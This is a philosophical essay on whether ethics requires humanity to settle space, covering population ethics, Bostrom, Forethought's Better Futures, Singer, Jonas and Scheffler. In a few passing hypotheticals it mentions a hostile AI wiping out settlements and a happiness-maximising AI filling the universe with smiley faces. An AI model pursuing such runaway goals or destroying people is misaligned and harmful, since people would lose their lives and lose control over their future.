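On a *person-affecting* view, one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for someone. An empty planet isn't worse for the people who might have lived there, because they never exist. Gottlieb (2023), in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, quotes the philosopher John Broome's argument for this last point. If living were better for a person than never living, then never living would have been worse for her. But if she had never lived, there would have been nobody for it to be worse for.

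If this is right, the 10<sup>38</sup> unlived lives are no loss. Bostrom argues that if nobody alive today will live to benefit from cosmic expansion, a utilitarian with this view should think extinction is bad mainly because it would cut existing lives short. He puts the loss at perhaps 40 years for each of the 6 billion people alive when he wrote, or 240 billion years of life, which is roughly the same scale as world poverty or disease. A person-affecting utilitarian might then reasonably work on preventing extinction or on either of these other problems.

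However, Bostrom thinks some people now alive might live long enough to benefit, because technology could greatly extend their lives. He thinks putting the chance below about 1 per cent would be overconfident, because technological forecasts have been so unreliable. A 1 per cent chance of a billion good years is worth 10 million years in expectation, if each further year is as valuable as the last. He isn't sure that extra resources would help people this much, since Bill Gates doesn't seem dramatically happier than many people of modest means. But advanced technology might turn resources into longer lives and greater mental powers, and further gains in these might not lose value in the same way.

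If so, a person-affecting utilitarian has a strong reason to want expansion, and to want it soon. A utilitarian who counts every possible life would accept a 10-million-year delay for one percentage point of safety, but people alive today would die of old age before they could benefit from it. The person-affecting utilitarian has to weigh the danger of going too fast against the danger that expansion will come too late for anyone now alive.

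Gottlieb finds the strict person-affecting view implausible. On a moderate version, creating a good life has some value, but less than helping someone who already exists. He thinks this version would still make the future enormously important. If humanity has a 1 per cent chance of surviving for the billion years that Earth stays habitable, with 10 billion people in each century, we should expect at least 10<sup>15</sup> future people. Even if each counted for only a thousandth as much as someone alive now, together they would count for over a hundred times as much as the present population. But this calculation doesn't depend on anyone leaving Earth, so it supports protecting the future but doesn't show that the future must be in space.

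Averagism, the view that an outcome is as good as the average life in it, leads to a similar result. Gottlieb argues that averagists should care a great deal about the future, because future people will greatly outnumber present ones and so largely determine the average. But if people on new planets live as well as people at home, the average is the same with ten billion people as with 10<sup>23</sup>. An averagist would want to settle other planets only if doing so made lives better.

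### How far value adds up

Bostrom needs only some significant part of value to keep growing in proportion to the population. Other parts, such as the value of diversity, might grow more slowly, but the proportional part will eventually outweigh them, as with the open-ended want in the previous section. But if all moral value has a ceiling and one flourishing planet could come close to it, the other stars can add very little.

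In 2025 the research organisation Forethought published *Better Futures*, a series of essays about how much of the achievable value a future would contain. One of them, *No Easy Eutopia*, distinguishes "easygoing" moral views, on which many different futures would be close to the best, from "fussy" ones, on which few would. A view on which value is proportional to the resources that people use well is extremely fussy. On that view, if 4.1 billion galaxies are within reach, as Armstrong and Sandberg thought they might be, a civilisation that made only our own galaxy a paradise would achieve less than a billionth of the possible value.

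That fraction can make such a future sound barren. *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* notes that a future with only a hundred-thousandth of the value of the best one might be our own world without the harm and pain. The people in it could have wonderful lives, and the fraction would be small only because there could have been far more of them or their lives could have been even better.

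Forethought argues that most plausible views are fussy, including ones with a ceiling. A view with a ceiling could be fussy if the ceiling applies only to good things. Suppose no amount of good can be worth more than 1,000, but each settled planet contains some injustice with a value of −1, and these harms keep adding up. Once the civilisation has more than a thousand planets, the total is negative even if the good has reached its ceiling. On this view, a civilisation should stop expanding long before it runs out of stars.

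*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* discusses a model from the essays in which the value of the future is the product of several factors, each between zero and one. If one factor is the share of available resources that people use and another is how good their values are, doubling either doubles the total. A civilisation with poor values could therefore gain as much from improving them as from reaching twice as many galaxies. The post objects that the model leaves out futures that are worse than nothing. Using more resources would make such a future even worse.

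In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) concludes that improving the future if we survive deserves about as high a priority as making sure we survive. He thinks there is more to gain from improving the future and that fewer people are working on it, though progress is probably harder. This conflicts with Bostrom's earlier advice to utilitarians to concentrate on existential risk, at least if that means only making eventual settlement more likely.

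An outcome can be likely even if it is a small fraction of the possibilities, because people may aim for it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce a machine that can fly, yet aircraft are common because people set out to build them. Likewise, whether a civilisation with vast resources would achieve most of the possible value depends partly on whether anyone tries to.

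### Fifty million years from now

Many utilitarians accept the premise that later lives count equally, because the date of someone's pain seems irrelevant to how much it matters. Bostrom says his conclusion could survive some discounting, which means giving later lives less weight. But the discount rate would have to be extremely low for most of the supercluster to matter, because light takes about 50 million years to reach the galaxies near its centre. If each life counted for one part in a million less with every year that passed, 10<sup>23</sup> people living 50 million years from now would together count for about as much as 20 people today.

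The same rate would make much less difference within our own galaxy. Hart calculated that settlers could cross most of it in about 650,000 years, and people alive then would have about half the weight of people today. If 10<sup>10</sup> people lived around each of the galaxy's hundred billion stars, their total weight would still be billions of times that of the present population. At this rate, there is still a strong reason to settle the galaxy but hardly any to settle the more distant parts of the supercluster. At 1 per cent a year, even settling the galaxy would count for nothing.

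### Would more lives mean more good?

Bostrom's argument requires the future to be good overall. In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018) begin by asking what would happen if people took something like today's world into space. They think that the average human life is worth living but that the average farmed animal's life probably isn't. Wild animals may also suffer more than they benefit, since many small species have large numbers of young that die soon after birth. There are between 100 million and 10 billion insects and spiders for every human.

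In Brauner and Grosse-Holz's model, settling space has a positive expected value if animals count in proportion to their number of neurons, and a negative one if they count in proportion to the square root of that number. For example, suppose that a human has a million times as many neurons as an insect, that there are 10,000 insects for each human, and that human lives are as good, per unit of weight, as insect lives are bad. By neuron count, the 10,000 insects together count for a hundredth of a human, so the total is positive. By square root, each insect counts for a thousandth of a human, so together they count for ten humans and the total is negative. Brauner and Grosse-Holz have low confidence in the model's assumptions and say that changing them could reverse the result.

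Brauner and Grosse-Holz have more confidence in an argument about what future people will want. People with powerful technology will shape the world to suit themselves. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think these people will probably value some of what we value, or things we don't mind either way, and will hardly ever want exactly what we consider bad, so the expected result is positive. This helps supply the premise about motive, but people can cause great harm without wanting to. As Brauner and Grosse-Holz acknowledge, factory farms exist because people like meat, not because they want animals to suffer.

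One reason to keep humanity alive is that wiser descendants could decide whether to expand. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think this option adds little value, because the worst futures are probably ones run by indifferent or malicious agents, who would decide badly. Overall, they conclude that reducing the risk of extinction ranges from neutral to extremely good, depending on one's moral view.

Gottlieb compares two numbers. One is how much good we expect for each unit of suffering, which we can call e. The other is how much good it takes to outweigh a unit of suffering, n. If S is the total amount of suffering, the value of the future is

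S × (e − n)

Suppose we expect 20 units of good for each unit of suffering. Someone who thinks 10 units of good outweigh one of suffering will consider the future worth having, and someone who thinks it takes 50 won't. If people settle a thousand times as many planets in the same way, there will be a thousand times as much good and a thousand times as much suffering. The future will then be a thousand times better by the first person's standard and a thousand times worse by the second's. The size of the universe therefore affects how good or bad expansion could be, but doesn't determine whether we should expand.

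To help people find their own n, Gottlieb borrows a thought experiment. You can create a world where x people live in a utopia and 100 others suffer extremely, and you have to name the smallest x that would make this worthwhile. A strong *negative utilitarian*, who counts only suffering, would refuse to create this world, however large x was. But even they might favour expansion if it could prevent suffering. If other planets already contain suffering animals, settlers might be able to help them. And if humanity stayed at home, aliens or an uncontrolled AI might take the same planets and cause more suffering there. Without such a reason to expand, a negative utilitarian would want to leave the planets empty.

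### Torres and Ćirković on war in space

In a 2018 article, the philosopher Phil Torres argued that settling space would probably cause immense suffering. Settlers would develop into many new species with different cultures and religions, which would live in permanent fear of one another when they weren't at war. Torres relies on Thomas Hobbes's view that people need a powerful government to keep the peace. Such a government is hard to imagine across the distances between stars. Gottlieb cites an estimate, based on historical empires, that a government can't work if a message takes more than about three months to arrive, and light takes more than four years to reach the nearest star.

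Ćirković (2019), in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, replied that Torres attributes biological instincts to post-human beings. As in his earlier argument against galactic empires, he expects beings without genes to leave behind instincts such as aggression. This seems too confident, because rivals can also fight over resources or ideas. Ćirković accepts that such conflicts could happen but thinks critics have to show that the conflicts would lead to violence.

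Ćirković's practical objections are better. An invading fleet would be far from its supplies, and the defenders could destroy anything worth stealing. The invaders would usually do better to settle one of the billions of undefended stars. Torres had also suggested weapons that could destroy galaxies. Ćirković calculates that pulling our galaxy's stars apart would take more energy than 3,000 suns would release if all their mass were converted to energy, and he knows of no process that could release so much.

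Ćirković also argues that if diversity leads to war, the same danger exists on Earth, where technology may create very different kinds of people anyway and enemies are much closer together. Torres would then have to oppose diversity on Earth as well. But this argument shows only that staying on Earth may be dangerous too, and it gives little idea of how much suffering a settled galaxy would contain.

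Torres makes another argument that doesn't depend on war. With so many beings in existence, someone somewhere would probably run simulations in which billions of people suffer. Like Hart's argument about aliens, this one works even if only one actor behaves this way. Ćirković answers that Torres ignores the good simulations that could make up for the bad ones. That is a fair reply for an ordinary utilitarian, but it won't satisfy anyone who thinks no amount of happiness can outweigh extreme suffering.

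Ćirković himself argues that a machine built to make as many spaceships as possible would easily defeat one built to make paperclips, so we shouldn't expect every strange goal to be equally common among agents that spread. This should worry utilitarians, because the spaceship machine, like the Locusts, might fill the universe without producing anything utilitarians value.

Gottlieb thinks such dangers are real but wants to compare them with the dangers of staying on Earth. Daniel Deudney has warned that people able to deflect asteroids could also aim them at Earth. Gottlieb replies that bases around the solar system could intercept natural asteroids sooner, so the total danger might fall. If pressed, he would say that we should colonise space, but he isn't especially confident.

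### A refuge, and who it saves

Baum says that consequentialists should recommend expansion only if nothing else would do more good for the same effort, even if expansion would improve the universe. He calculates that a civilisation around a billion stars, lasting until the stars burned out, could have about 10<sup>23</sup> times as much energy as one on Earth. But if expansion also took 10<sup>23</sup> times as much effort as reducing poverty, it might not be worthwhile. Nobody can estimate the effort yet, because the technology doesn't exist. Baum therefore recommends keeping civilisation intact and developing technologies that might make settlement easier.

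Doubts about whether expansion is possible reduce its expected value but may not make it small. If the supercluster could support 10<sup>23</sup> people and there is a one in a million chance that we can settle it, the expected population is still 10<sup>17</sup>. But nobody has evidence precise enough to distinguish one in a million from one in 10<sup>30</sup>, and at the lower probability the expected population is far less than one person.

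Expansion might also help keep civilisation intact. Gottlieb sets out the argument that a disaster can't wipe out humanity if it doesn't reach every settlement. Suppose that in a given century there is a 5 per cent chance of a disaster that would destroy every settlement, as a hostile AI might, and each settlement also faces its own 5 per cent chance of destruction. The chance of extinction is about 9.8 per cent with one settlement and 5.2 per cent with two, but it stays above 5 per cent even with a thousand. Most of the protection in this example comes from the second settlement, so safety alone gives little reason to settle a galaxy.

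The philosopher James Johnson-Schwartz and several colleagues have questioned who would benefit from a space colony built as a refuge. If a catastrophe destroyed civilisation on Earth, the settlers and their descendants would survive, but people on Earth would still die. In *We the Living*, Ćirković (2026) objects to critics who ask which part of humanity a colony would save. He says nobody would ask whom a lifeboat was for before launching it, or deny that eradicating smallpox was good for humanity because the last cases were in other people's countries.

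The lifeboat comparison fits settlers who would otherwise have been on Earth when the catastrophe struck. But most people who owed their lives to a refuge would be born later and would otherwise never have existed. Eradicating smallpox spared many people who would have existed anyway and caught the disease. Someone with a strict person-affecting view can therefore be glad that smallpox was eradicated without counting the existence of the refuge's later generations as a benefit. Ćirković's comparison works for those generations only if it is good for humanity to continue, apart from any good it does to particular people.

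In his reply to Torres, Ćirković says space settlement doesn't need a consequentialist justification. He mentions other moral views that support it as a way to ensure human survival and spread life and reason through the universe. Someone who thinks spreading life is good in itself comes much closer than a utilitarian to valuing expansion for its own sake. But even this person would have no reason to send out machines that merely occupied territory.

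### Turning matter into value

By Bostrom's figures, one star could support 10<sup>25</sup> simulated people, a hundred times as many as the biological humans that the whole supercluster could support. If simulated lives are as good as ours, a utilitarian could therefore do more good by converting one star system into computers than by filling 10<sup>13</sup> star systems with ordinary cities, so how a civilisation uses its matter can be much more important than how far it spreads.

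The most extreme proposal, which Baum and Owe (2022) call "radical optimization" in *Earth-Cosmos Binary*, is to rearrange all accessible matter into whatever produces the most value. If pleasure is all that matters, the result is *hedonium*, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. Hedonium might not involve anything we would recognise as a happy life. If the most efficient design repeated someone's first bite of cheesecake forever, a person who valued only pleasure would have to prefer it to cities full of people with friends and plans. Many people who like the idea of a universe full of happy lives would presumably reject a universe full of hedonium, because they value the lives as well as the pleasure.

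Humans are also made of matter, and evolution is unlikely to have produced the best possible arrangement of it. Baum and Owe ask whether we should let something better replace us if everyone would die as a result. They find arguments on both sides. It seems wrong to favour our own species just because it is ours, but it also seems unfair to ask people to give up their lives and everyone they care about.

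Baum and Owe's compromise is to preserve Earth and its surroundings for the life already here and to optimise the rest. Even if the optimisers left our entire galaxy alone, they would lose only one of the 4.1 billion galaxies that might be within reach. Baum and Owe report that Bostrom supported a compromise of this kind in 2014. They add that we could also preserve any other inhabited planets.

A strict utilitarian would still object, because a small share of the universe can be a great deal in absolute terms. Our galaxy's stars could support about 10<sup>36</sup> simulated people. Baum and Owe admit they can't definitively refute this objection, but they think the compromise has other advantages. It might prevent a war between people who want to preserve humanity and people who want to replace it. It would also limit the damage from a mistake. If an AI meant to maximise happiness filled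 the rest of the universe with smiley faces, life on Earth would survive, as long as the AI respected the boundary.

They are less sympathetic to people who want to preserve the whole universe. They think that because it would be terrible to turn Earth into a dead planet, it would clearly be good to turn dead planets into something like Earth. Someone who values untouched places could agree about Earth but still object to transforming dead planets, because a planet can be worth less than Earth and still be worth leaving alone.

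### Selling the stars

Baum and Owe divide the universe between moral views. In *Is the potential astronomical waste in our universe too small to care about?* (2014), the computer engineer Wei Dai considers a trade between moral views across different possible universes. Dai starts from a model in which someone unsure about ethics imagines a parliament where each moral view has votes in proportion to how likely it is to be right.

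Suppose you give half the votes to total utilitarians, who want to maximise the sum of welfare, and half to people who think keeping promises is equally important in a universe of any size. You are equally likely to live in a small universe or in one with a thousand times the resources, and you don't yet know which. The utilitarians would give up all their votes in the small universe for all the votes in the large one. The promise-keepers would lose nothing on balance from this trade, and they would gain if the utilitarians added a small concession.

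Our universe seems able to support only limited computation, so it may be small compared with others that could have existed. If so, Dai suggests, the utilitarians should behave as though they had already sold their votes in this one. Someone with strong utilitarian sympathies might then give hardly any weight to settling the stars, even though the number of possible lives is enormous by ordinary standards.

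However, nobody made this trade. Utilitarians who find themselves in the small universe can do more good by keeping their votes, and it isn't clear why an agreement they would have made should bind them. Dai's later post, *Beyond Astronomical Waste*, accepts that a total utilitarian may not be persuaded. It suggests looking for sources of value far greater than anything we could create in our own universe. If there are any, a utilitarian who could influence them might have a better use for resources than populating space.

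## Does being able to do something create a duty to do it?

Philosophers often say that "ought" implies "can", meaning that you have a duty to do something only if you are able to do it. Nobody has a duty to stop an earthquake, for example, because nobody can. It doesn't follow that an agent able to fill a galaxy with happy people ought to do so, though ability can still affect what an agent ought to do.

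### Reversing the principle

The principle is:

If an agent ought to do A, then it can do A.

If "ought" implies "can", an agent that can't do A has no duty to do it. But being able to do A doesn't by itself create a duty to do it. Similarly, all whales are mammals, so an animal that isn't a mammal isn't a whale, but many mammals aren't whales.

The reversed principle, that "can" implies "ought", also conflicts with the original, that "ought" implies "can". A surgeon can spend all of this afternoon operating or all of it playing golf. If "can" implied "ought", she would have a duty to do each, and presumably a duty to do both. Since "ought" implies "can", she would then be able to do both, which is false. The reversed principle would also give her a duty to poison her patients, because she is able to.

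Ability matters to duty because being unable to do something is an excuse for not doing it. No doctor in 1900 could give penicillin to a patient with pneumonia, so no doctor had a duty to. A doctor today who has penicillin and lets such a patient die without it does something terrible. But doctors already had a reason to save their patients, and penicillin gave them a new way to act on it. Penicillin also made it possible to breed resistant bacteria and release them in a hospital, and nobody has a duty to do that.

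### The technological imperative

Hasan Ozbekhan, a theorist of planning, thought that technological societies act on the principle that "can implies ought", though few people would defend it when stated outright. In *The Triumph of Technology: "Can" Implies "Ought"* (System Development Corporation, 1967), he charged them with letting feasibility set their goals. In his view, they find out what they can build and then treat building it as a task.

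Ozbekhan proposed choosing norms first, by deciding what sort of future would be worth having, and then judging feasibility in light of them. He thought this would free policy from "expediency" and let people judge it by its "relevance". For example, a city council with new machinery for building elevated motorways would start by asking how people want to live in the city, rather than where the motorways could go. It would then consider whether any scheme it could carry out would help, and might end up not using the machinery.

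Feasibility still matters in this method, because planners can't use a goal that nobody can reach. The method is harder to follow than it sounds, because people often discover what they want by seeing what is possible. For example, a planner in 1900 probably wouldn't have listed being able to call a doctor from a mountainside as an aim of a good society.

The psychoanalyst Erich Fromm made the same charge in 1968, and many writers call the habit the *technological imperative*. The phrase covers several claims. The French politician Jacques Soustelle said of the atomic bomb that since it was possible, it was necessary. He might have meant that someone ought to build it, that a state with certain aims needed it, or that someone was bound to build it eventually. The last claim is a forecast and depends on the premise about motive that the cheesecake enthusiast left out.

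Winner (1977), in *Autonomous Technology*, calls Fromm's principle "technomania" and uses "technological imperative" for the requirements that come with a technology once people have chosen it. Cars are useless without fuel, roads and repair shops, so a society that decides to rely on them must provide these too. There was no shortage of donor hearts until surgeons could transplant them. New abilities create demands of this kind, and people often can't foresee them. A civilisation that founded one distant colony might have to found three more to keep it supplied. But the demands bind only those who want the technology to work, so they depend on a value as well as an ability.

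Critics also doubt that societies choose in the way Ozbekhan described. According to MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability*, historians and sociologists of technology now find the idea of inevitability laughable, because when they study how a technology developed, they find social, cultural and political choices. Feenberg argues in *Critical Theory of Technology* that we have to choose among many possible technologies and kinds of progress. If several technologies are feasible, feasibility alone can't determine which one we choose.

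Britain's ability to build Concorde, the supersonic airliner, doesn't explain why it did, even though the project looks like a good example of the technological imperative. Britain could have paid to support refugees from East Bengal instead. According to the philosopher Peter Singer's *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972), Britain had given £14.75 million to the nine million refugees by November 1971, while its share of Concorde's development costs had passed £275 million and looked likely to reach £440 million. Keeping all the refugees alive for a year would have cost about £464 million. If ministers were drawn to Concorde because it was a technical feat, their motive was a taste for technical feats. In the same year, the US Congress stopped paying for an American supersonic airliner.

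Ozbekhan's charge may still be true of some decisions. Winner grants that people choose many technical changes, but thinks that others can't be understood with words like "chosen" and "voluntary". The belief that nobody is choosing can do harm even if it is false. *Prophets of Inevitability* describes a Forbes report that warned that tracking devices could make us slaves of the state, then concluded that we should let the chips fall where they may because the technology was practically here. Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) quotes the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen, who say more generally that influential people's belief that technology drives history has real consequences.

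### The child in the pond

Singer described a duty that depends on ability. He argued that if we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. For example, if you pass a shallow pond and see a child drowning, you ought to wade in, because getting your clothes muddy is trivial next to the child's death.

Singer's principle adds two conditions to ability. Something bad must be about to happen, and we must be able to prevent it without sacrificing anything comparably important or doing something wrong in itself. You could wade into the pond when nobody is drowning, but you have no duty to. Singer also offers a weaker version, in which we must prevent something *very* bad if we can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant. He thinks even this version would transform our lives, because famine is very bad and buying new clothes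 to look well dressed is not morally significant.

The duty to prevent suffering extends to more people as our ability to help them grows. Singer thinks people may once have had good reason to help the poor of their own town before famine victims in India, because they could better judge what their neighbours needed. With fast transport and experts on the spot, they can now help a refugee in Bengal almost as effectively as someone on their own street.

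Singer also argues that other people's ability to help doesn't reduce my duty. Suppose that £5 from everyone in my position would be enough to save the refugees. If everyone actually gave £5, I wouldn't need to give more. But they won't, so I can prevent more suffering by giving more than £5.

Henry Sidgwick and J. O. Urmson objected that a moral code shouldn't go too far beyond what ordinary people can manage, or they may give up on it altogether. Singer replies that what people can manage and what they are likely to do depend heavily on what those around them expect. Giving away half your income sounds absurd where 5 per cent counts as generous, but it might sound stingy where people expected more. If he is right, a stricter moral code can increase what people are able to do.

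### Preventing harm and creating good

Singer's principle doesn't require anyone to fill an empty galaxy with good things, because nothing bad happens to a galaxy that stays empty. He says that the principle requires us only to prevent what is bad, "and not to promote what is good". (A revised text of his essay omits the "not". This is probably an accident, since the text still says that the argument would have no application if there were nothing bad we could prevent without too great a sacrifice.) You may be excused from preventing a harm if doing so would mean giving up an equally important good, but the principle never requires you to create a good where there is no harm to prevent.

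One could fairly ask why the duty should stop there. A drug that let healthy people live to 120 instead of 80 could be described as preventing deaths at 80 or as providing 40 more good years. It would be strange if our duty to hand it out depended on which description we used. A consequentialist will add that a given amount of value is worth the same whether it comes from removing something bad or adding something good.

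The drug would go to people who already exist, though, and each of them would lose something by not getting it. That gives them a claim to it, similar to the drowning child's claim on whoever walks past. On a person-affecting view, the people who might have lived in the galaxy have no such claim, so someone who holds that view can accept everything Singer says about famine and still think we owe those possible people nothing.

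### Power as a reason to hold back

A new ability can also bring duties of restraint. The philosopher Hans Jonas pointed out that the commandment against killing exists because people are able to kill and often want to.

Jonas (1973) argues in *Technology and Responsibility* that new kinds of power widen our responsibilities. For most of history, people's actions had a short reach. Farmers ploughed the earth every year without wearing it out, and fishing fleets couldn't empty the sea. Ethics dealt with neighbours and contemporaries, and nobody blamed a careful, well-meaning person for the remote effects of his actions. Modern technology can damage the whole living world and change the lives of people who won't be born for centuries, so Jonas concludes that we are now responsible for both.

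This responsibility includes a duty to find out what our actions will do. Jonas thinks we can't fully carry out this duty, because our power to act exceeds our ability to predict the results. When we don't know the ultimate consequences of using a technology, he considers that a reason for restraint.

Jonas proposes the rule that the effects of what we do must be "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life". It is mainly a rule for governments, since few people could endanger humanity by themselves. Unlike Bostrom's argument for preventing extinction, it doesn't rely on the future being happy. Jonas thinks humanity ought to continue even if unhappiness always outweighs happiness. He admits he can't prove this. He says there is no logical contradiction in sacrificing the future to the present, and he believes modern science has undermined the foundations for such a duty.

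Restraint can have unforeseen consequences too. A government that banned every drug whose effects in a hundred years were unknown would let many people die now. Jonas's argument therefore seems strongest when acting is irreversible and waiting isn't. Settling a galaxy may be such a case, because a civilisation that waits a thousand years to understand what it is doing can still settle it afterwards, whereas self-copying probes may be impossible to call back.

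### Promoting a value and honouring it

Philip Pettit distinguished two ways of responding to a value in his 1991 essay "Consequentialism". To *promote* a value is to do whatever leads to the most of it in the world. To *honour* it is to live by it yourself, even when doing something else would bring about more of it. If you could stop ten other people from lying by telling one lie, you would have a reason to lie if you promote honesty, but you would refuse if you honour it.

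T. M. Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), criticised the idea that valuing something always means wanting more of it to exist. A woman who values friendship is loyal to her friends, enjoys their company and cares what happens to them. She may be glad when strangers make friends with each other. But if she betrayed one friend to make two new ones, we would doubt that she knew what friendship was. She can value friendship deeply without trying to maximise the number of friendships, her own or anyone else's.

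Whether an agent should promote a value or honour it affects whether being able to produce more of it creates a duty to do so. Suppose someone acquires a machine that can pick out a million pairs of strangers who would get on well. If friendship is something to promote, she now has a great deal to do, but if it is something to honour, she can go on much as before. Likewise, a civilisation could value happy lives, and show it by treating people well and never squandering a life, without planning to create as many lives as its technology allows.

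Consequentialists have a good answer to the story about betrayal. Someone who keeps working out whether to betray her friends is a bad friend, and probably won't have friends for long. So even a person who wanted as much friendship in the world as possible would have reason to become loyal and stop calculating. Peter Railton defended consequentialism along these lines in 1984. But the answer relies on human limits. An agent that could calculate perfectly, and betray a friend without becoming less reliable to anyone else, would lose this reason for loyalty.

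They can also argue from the machine example that if the woman could cure the loneliness of a million people by pushing a button, and couldn't be bothered, we might doubt that she valued friendship very much. Pettit, who is a consequentialist himself, adds an argument from simplicity. Nearly everyone agrees that we should promote some values, so his opponents have to recognise two kinds of response to values and explain when each is right.

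I think the button example shows that valuing friendship usually involves some reason to promote it. Scanlon can accept that, while denying that this is all there is to valuing friendship. A reason to push the button is also much weaker than a duty to spend your life building more buttons. The simplicity argument seems weak too, because simplicity does little to improve a theory that recommends betrayal in the wrong cases.

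### Permission to favour your own projects

Samuel Scheffler approached the problem from the agent's side. In *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982), he accepted that it is always permissible to bring about the best result, but denied that it is always compulsory. People care about their own projects far more than those projects matter to the world at large, and he thought morality should make room for that. So he allowed each agent to give its own interests extra weight. If the weight is M, an agent may decline to do something unless

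good done for others > M × cost to the agent

For example, if M is 1,000 and an action would leave you 1 unit worse off, you may decline as long as it would benefit others by no more than 1,000 units. Scheffler didn't give a figure for M, and it is hard to see how anyone could settle on one.

Shelly Kagan raised a more serious problem. Suppose you may keep $10,000 that could have saved a stranger's life, because the money counts for more when it is yours. If only the weights matter, you may apparently also kill a rich uncle to inherit $10,000, since the gain and the loss are the same. Scheffler's theory had no separate rule against harming people, because he doubted that anyone could justify such a rule when breaking it would lead to better results. He could limit the permission to cases where the agent merely fails to help, but then he would have to explain why harming is worse than not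 helping, and his theory was meant to avoid having to do that. A civilisation with this permission might also think itself entitled to clear an inhabited planet for its own projects, if M was large enough.

Consequentialists can also object to the permission itself. People care most about their own lives, which explains why they don't do more for others but may not justify it. Singer makes a similar point about famine. Hardly anyone will do everything he asks, but he thinks it would be dishonest to treat that as evidence that people have no duty to do it.

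### An empty galaxy within reach

Suppose a civilisation could fill a lifeless galaxy by launching one self-copying probe. Ten billion people would live good lives around each of a hundred billion stars, or 10<sup>21</sup> people in all. The launch would reduce the welfare of the civilisation's own members by about as much as ten good lives contain.

If "can" implied "ought", the civilisation would have conflicting duties to fill the galaxy, leave it empty and cover it in cheesecake, since it could do any of these. Ozbekhan would first ask what future the civilisation thought worth having, and only then consider the probe. If the answer was a modest number of people living well at home, the probe would be irrelevant.

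Under Singer's principle, the civilisation has no duty to launch, because there is nobody in the galaxy to rescue. If it could use the same resources to end a famine at home, it would have to do that first. But if additional happy lives make the world better, the civilisation would have a duty to launch under consequentialism, or under a version of Singer's principle that also covered creating good.

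Jonas would presumably want to know much more before the civilisation acted on this scale, because it would be irreversibly deciding the conditions of life for 10<sup>21</sup> people. He might make an exception if the civilisation's survival were in danger, but one or two settlements would probably be enough to protect it.

A civilisation that honours happy lives is free to launch the probe or not. If it does, it has to care how the settlers' lives go, so it couldn't send a probe that created people and then abandoned them.

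Scheffler's permission helps less here than it first appears to. With a cost of ten lives and a benefit of 10<sup>21</sup>, the civilisation could decline only if M were at least 10<sup>20</sup>, and nobody's interests deserve that much extra weight. Even if keeping the galaxy wild were the project it cared about most, and giving that up cost as much as a million lives, M would have to be at least 10<sup>15</sup>. But these figures assume that the last life adds as much value as the first. If value has a ceiling, and all the lives in the galaxy together were worth no more than 5,000 lives at home, the civilisation could leave the probe on the ground with M at 1,000, since a cost of ten lives would then let it decline anything worth up to 10,000.
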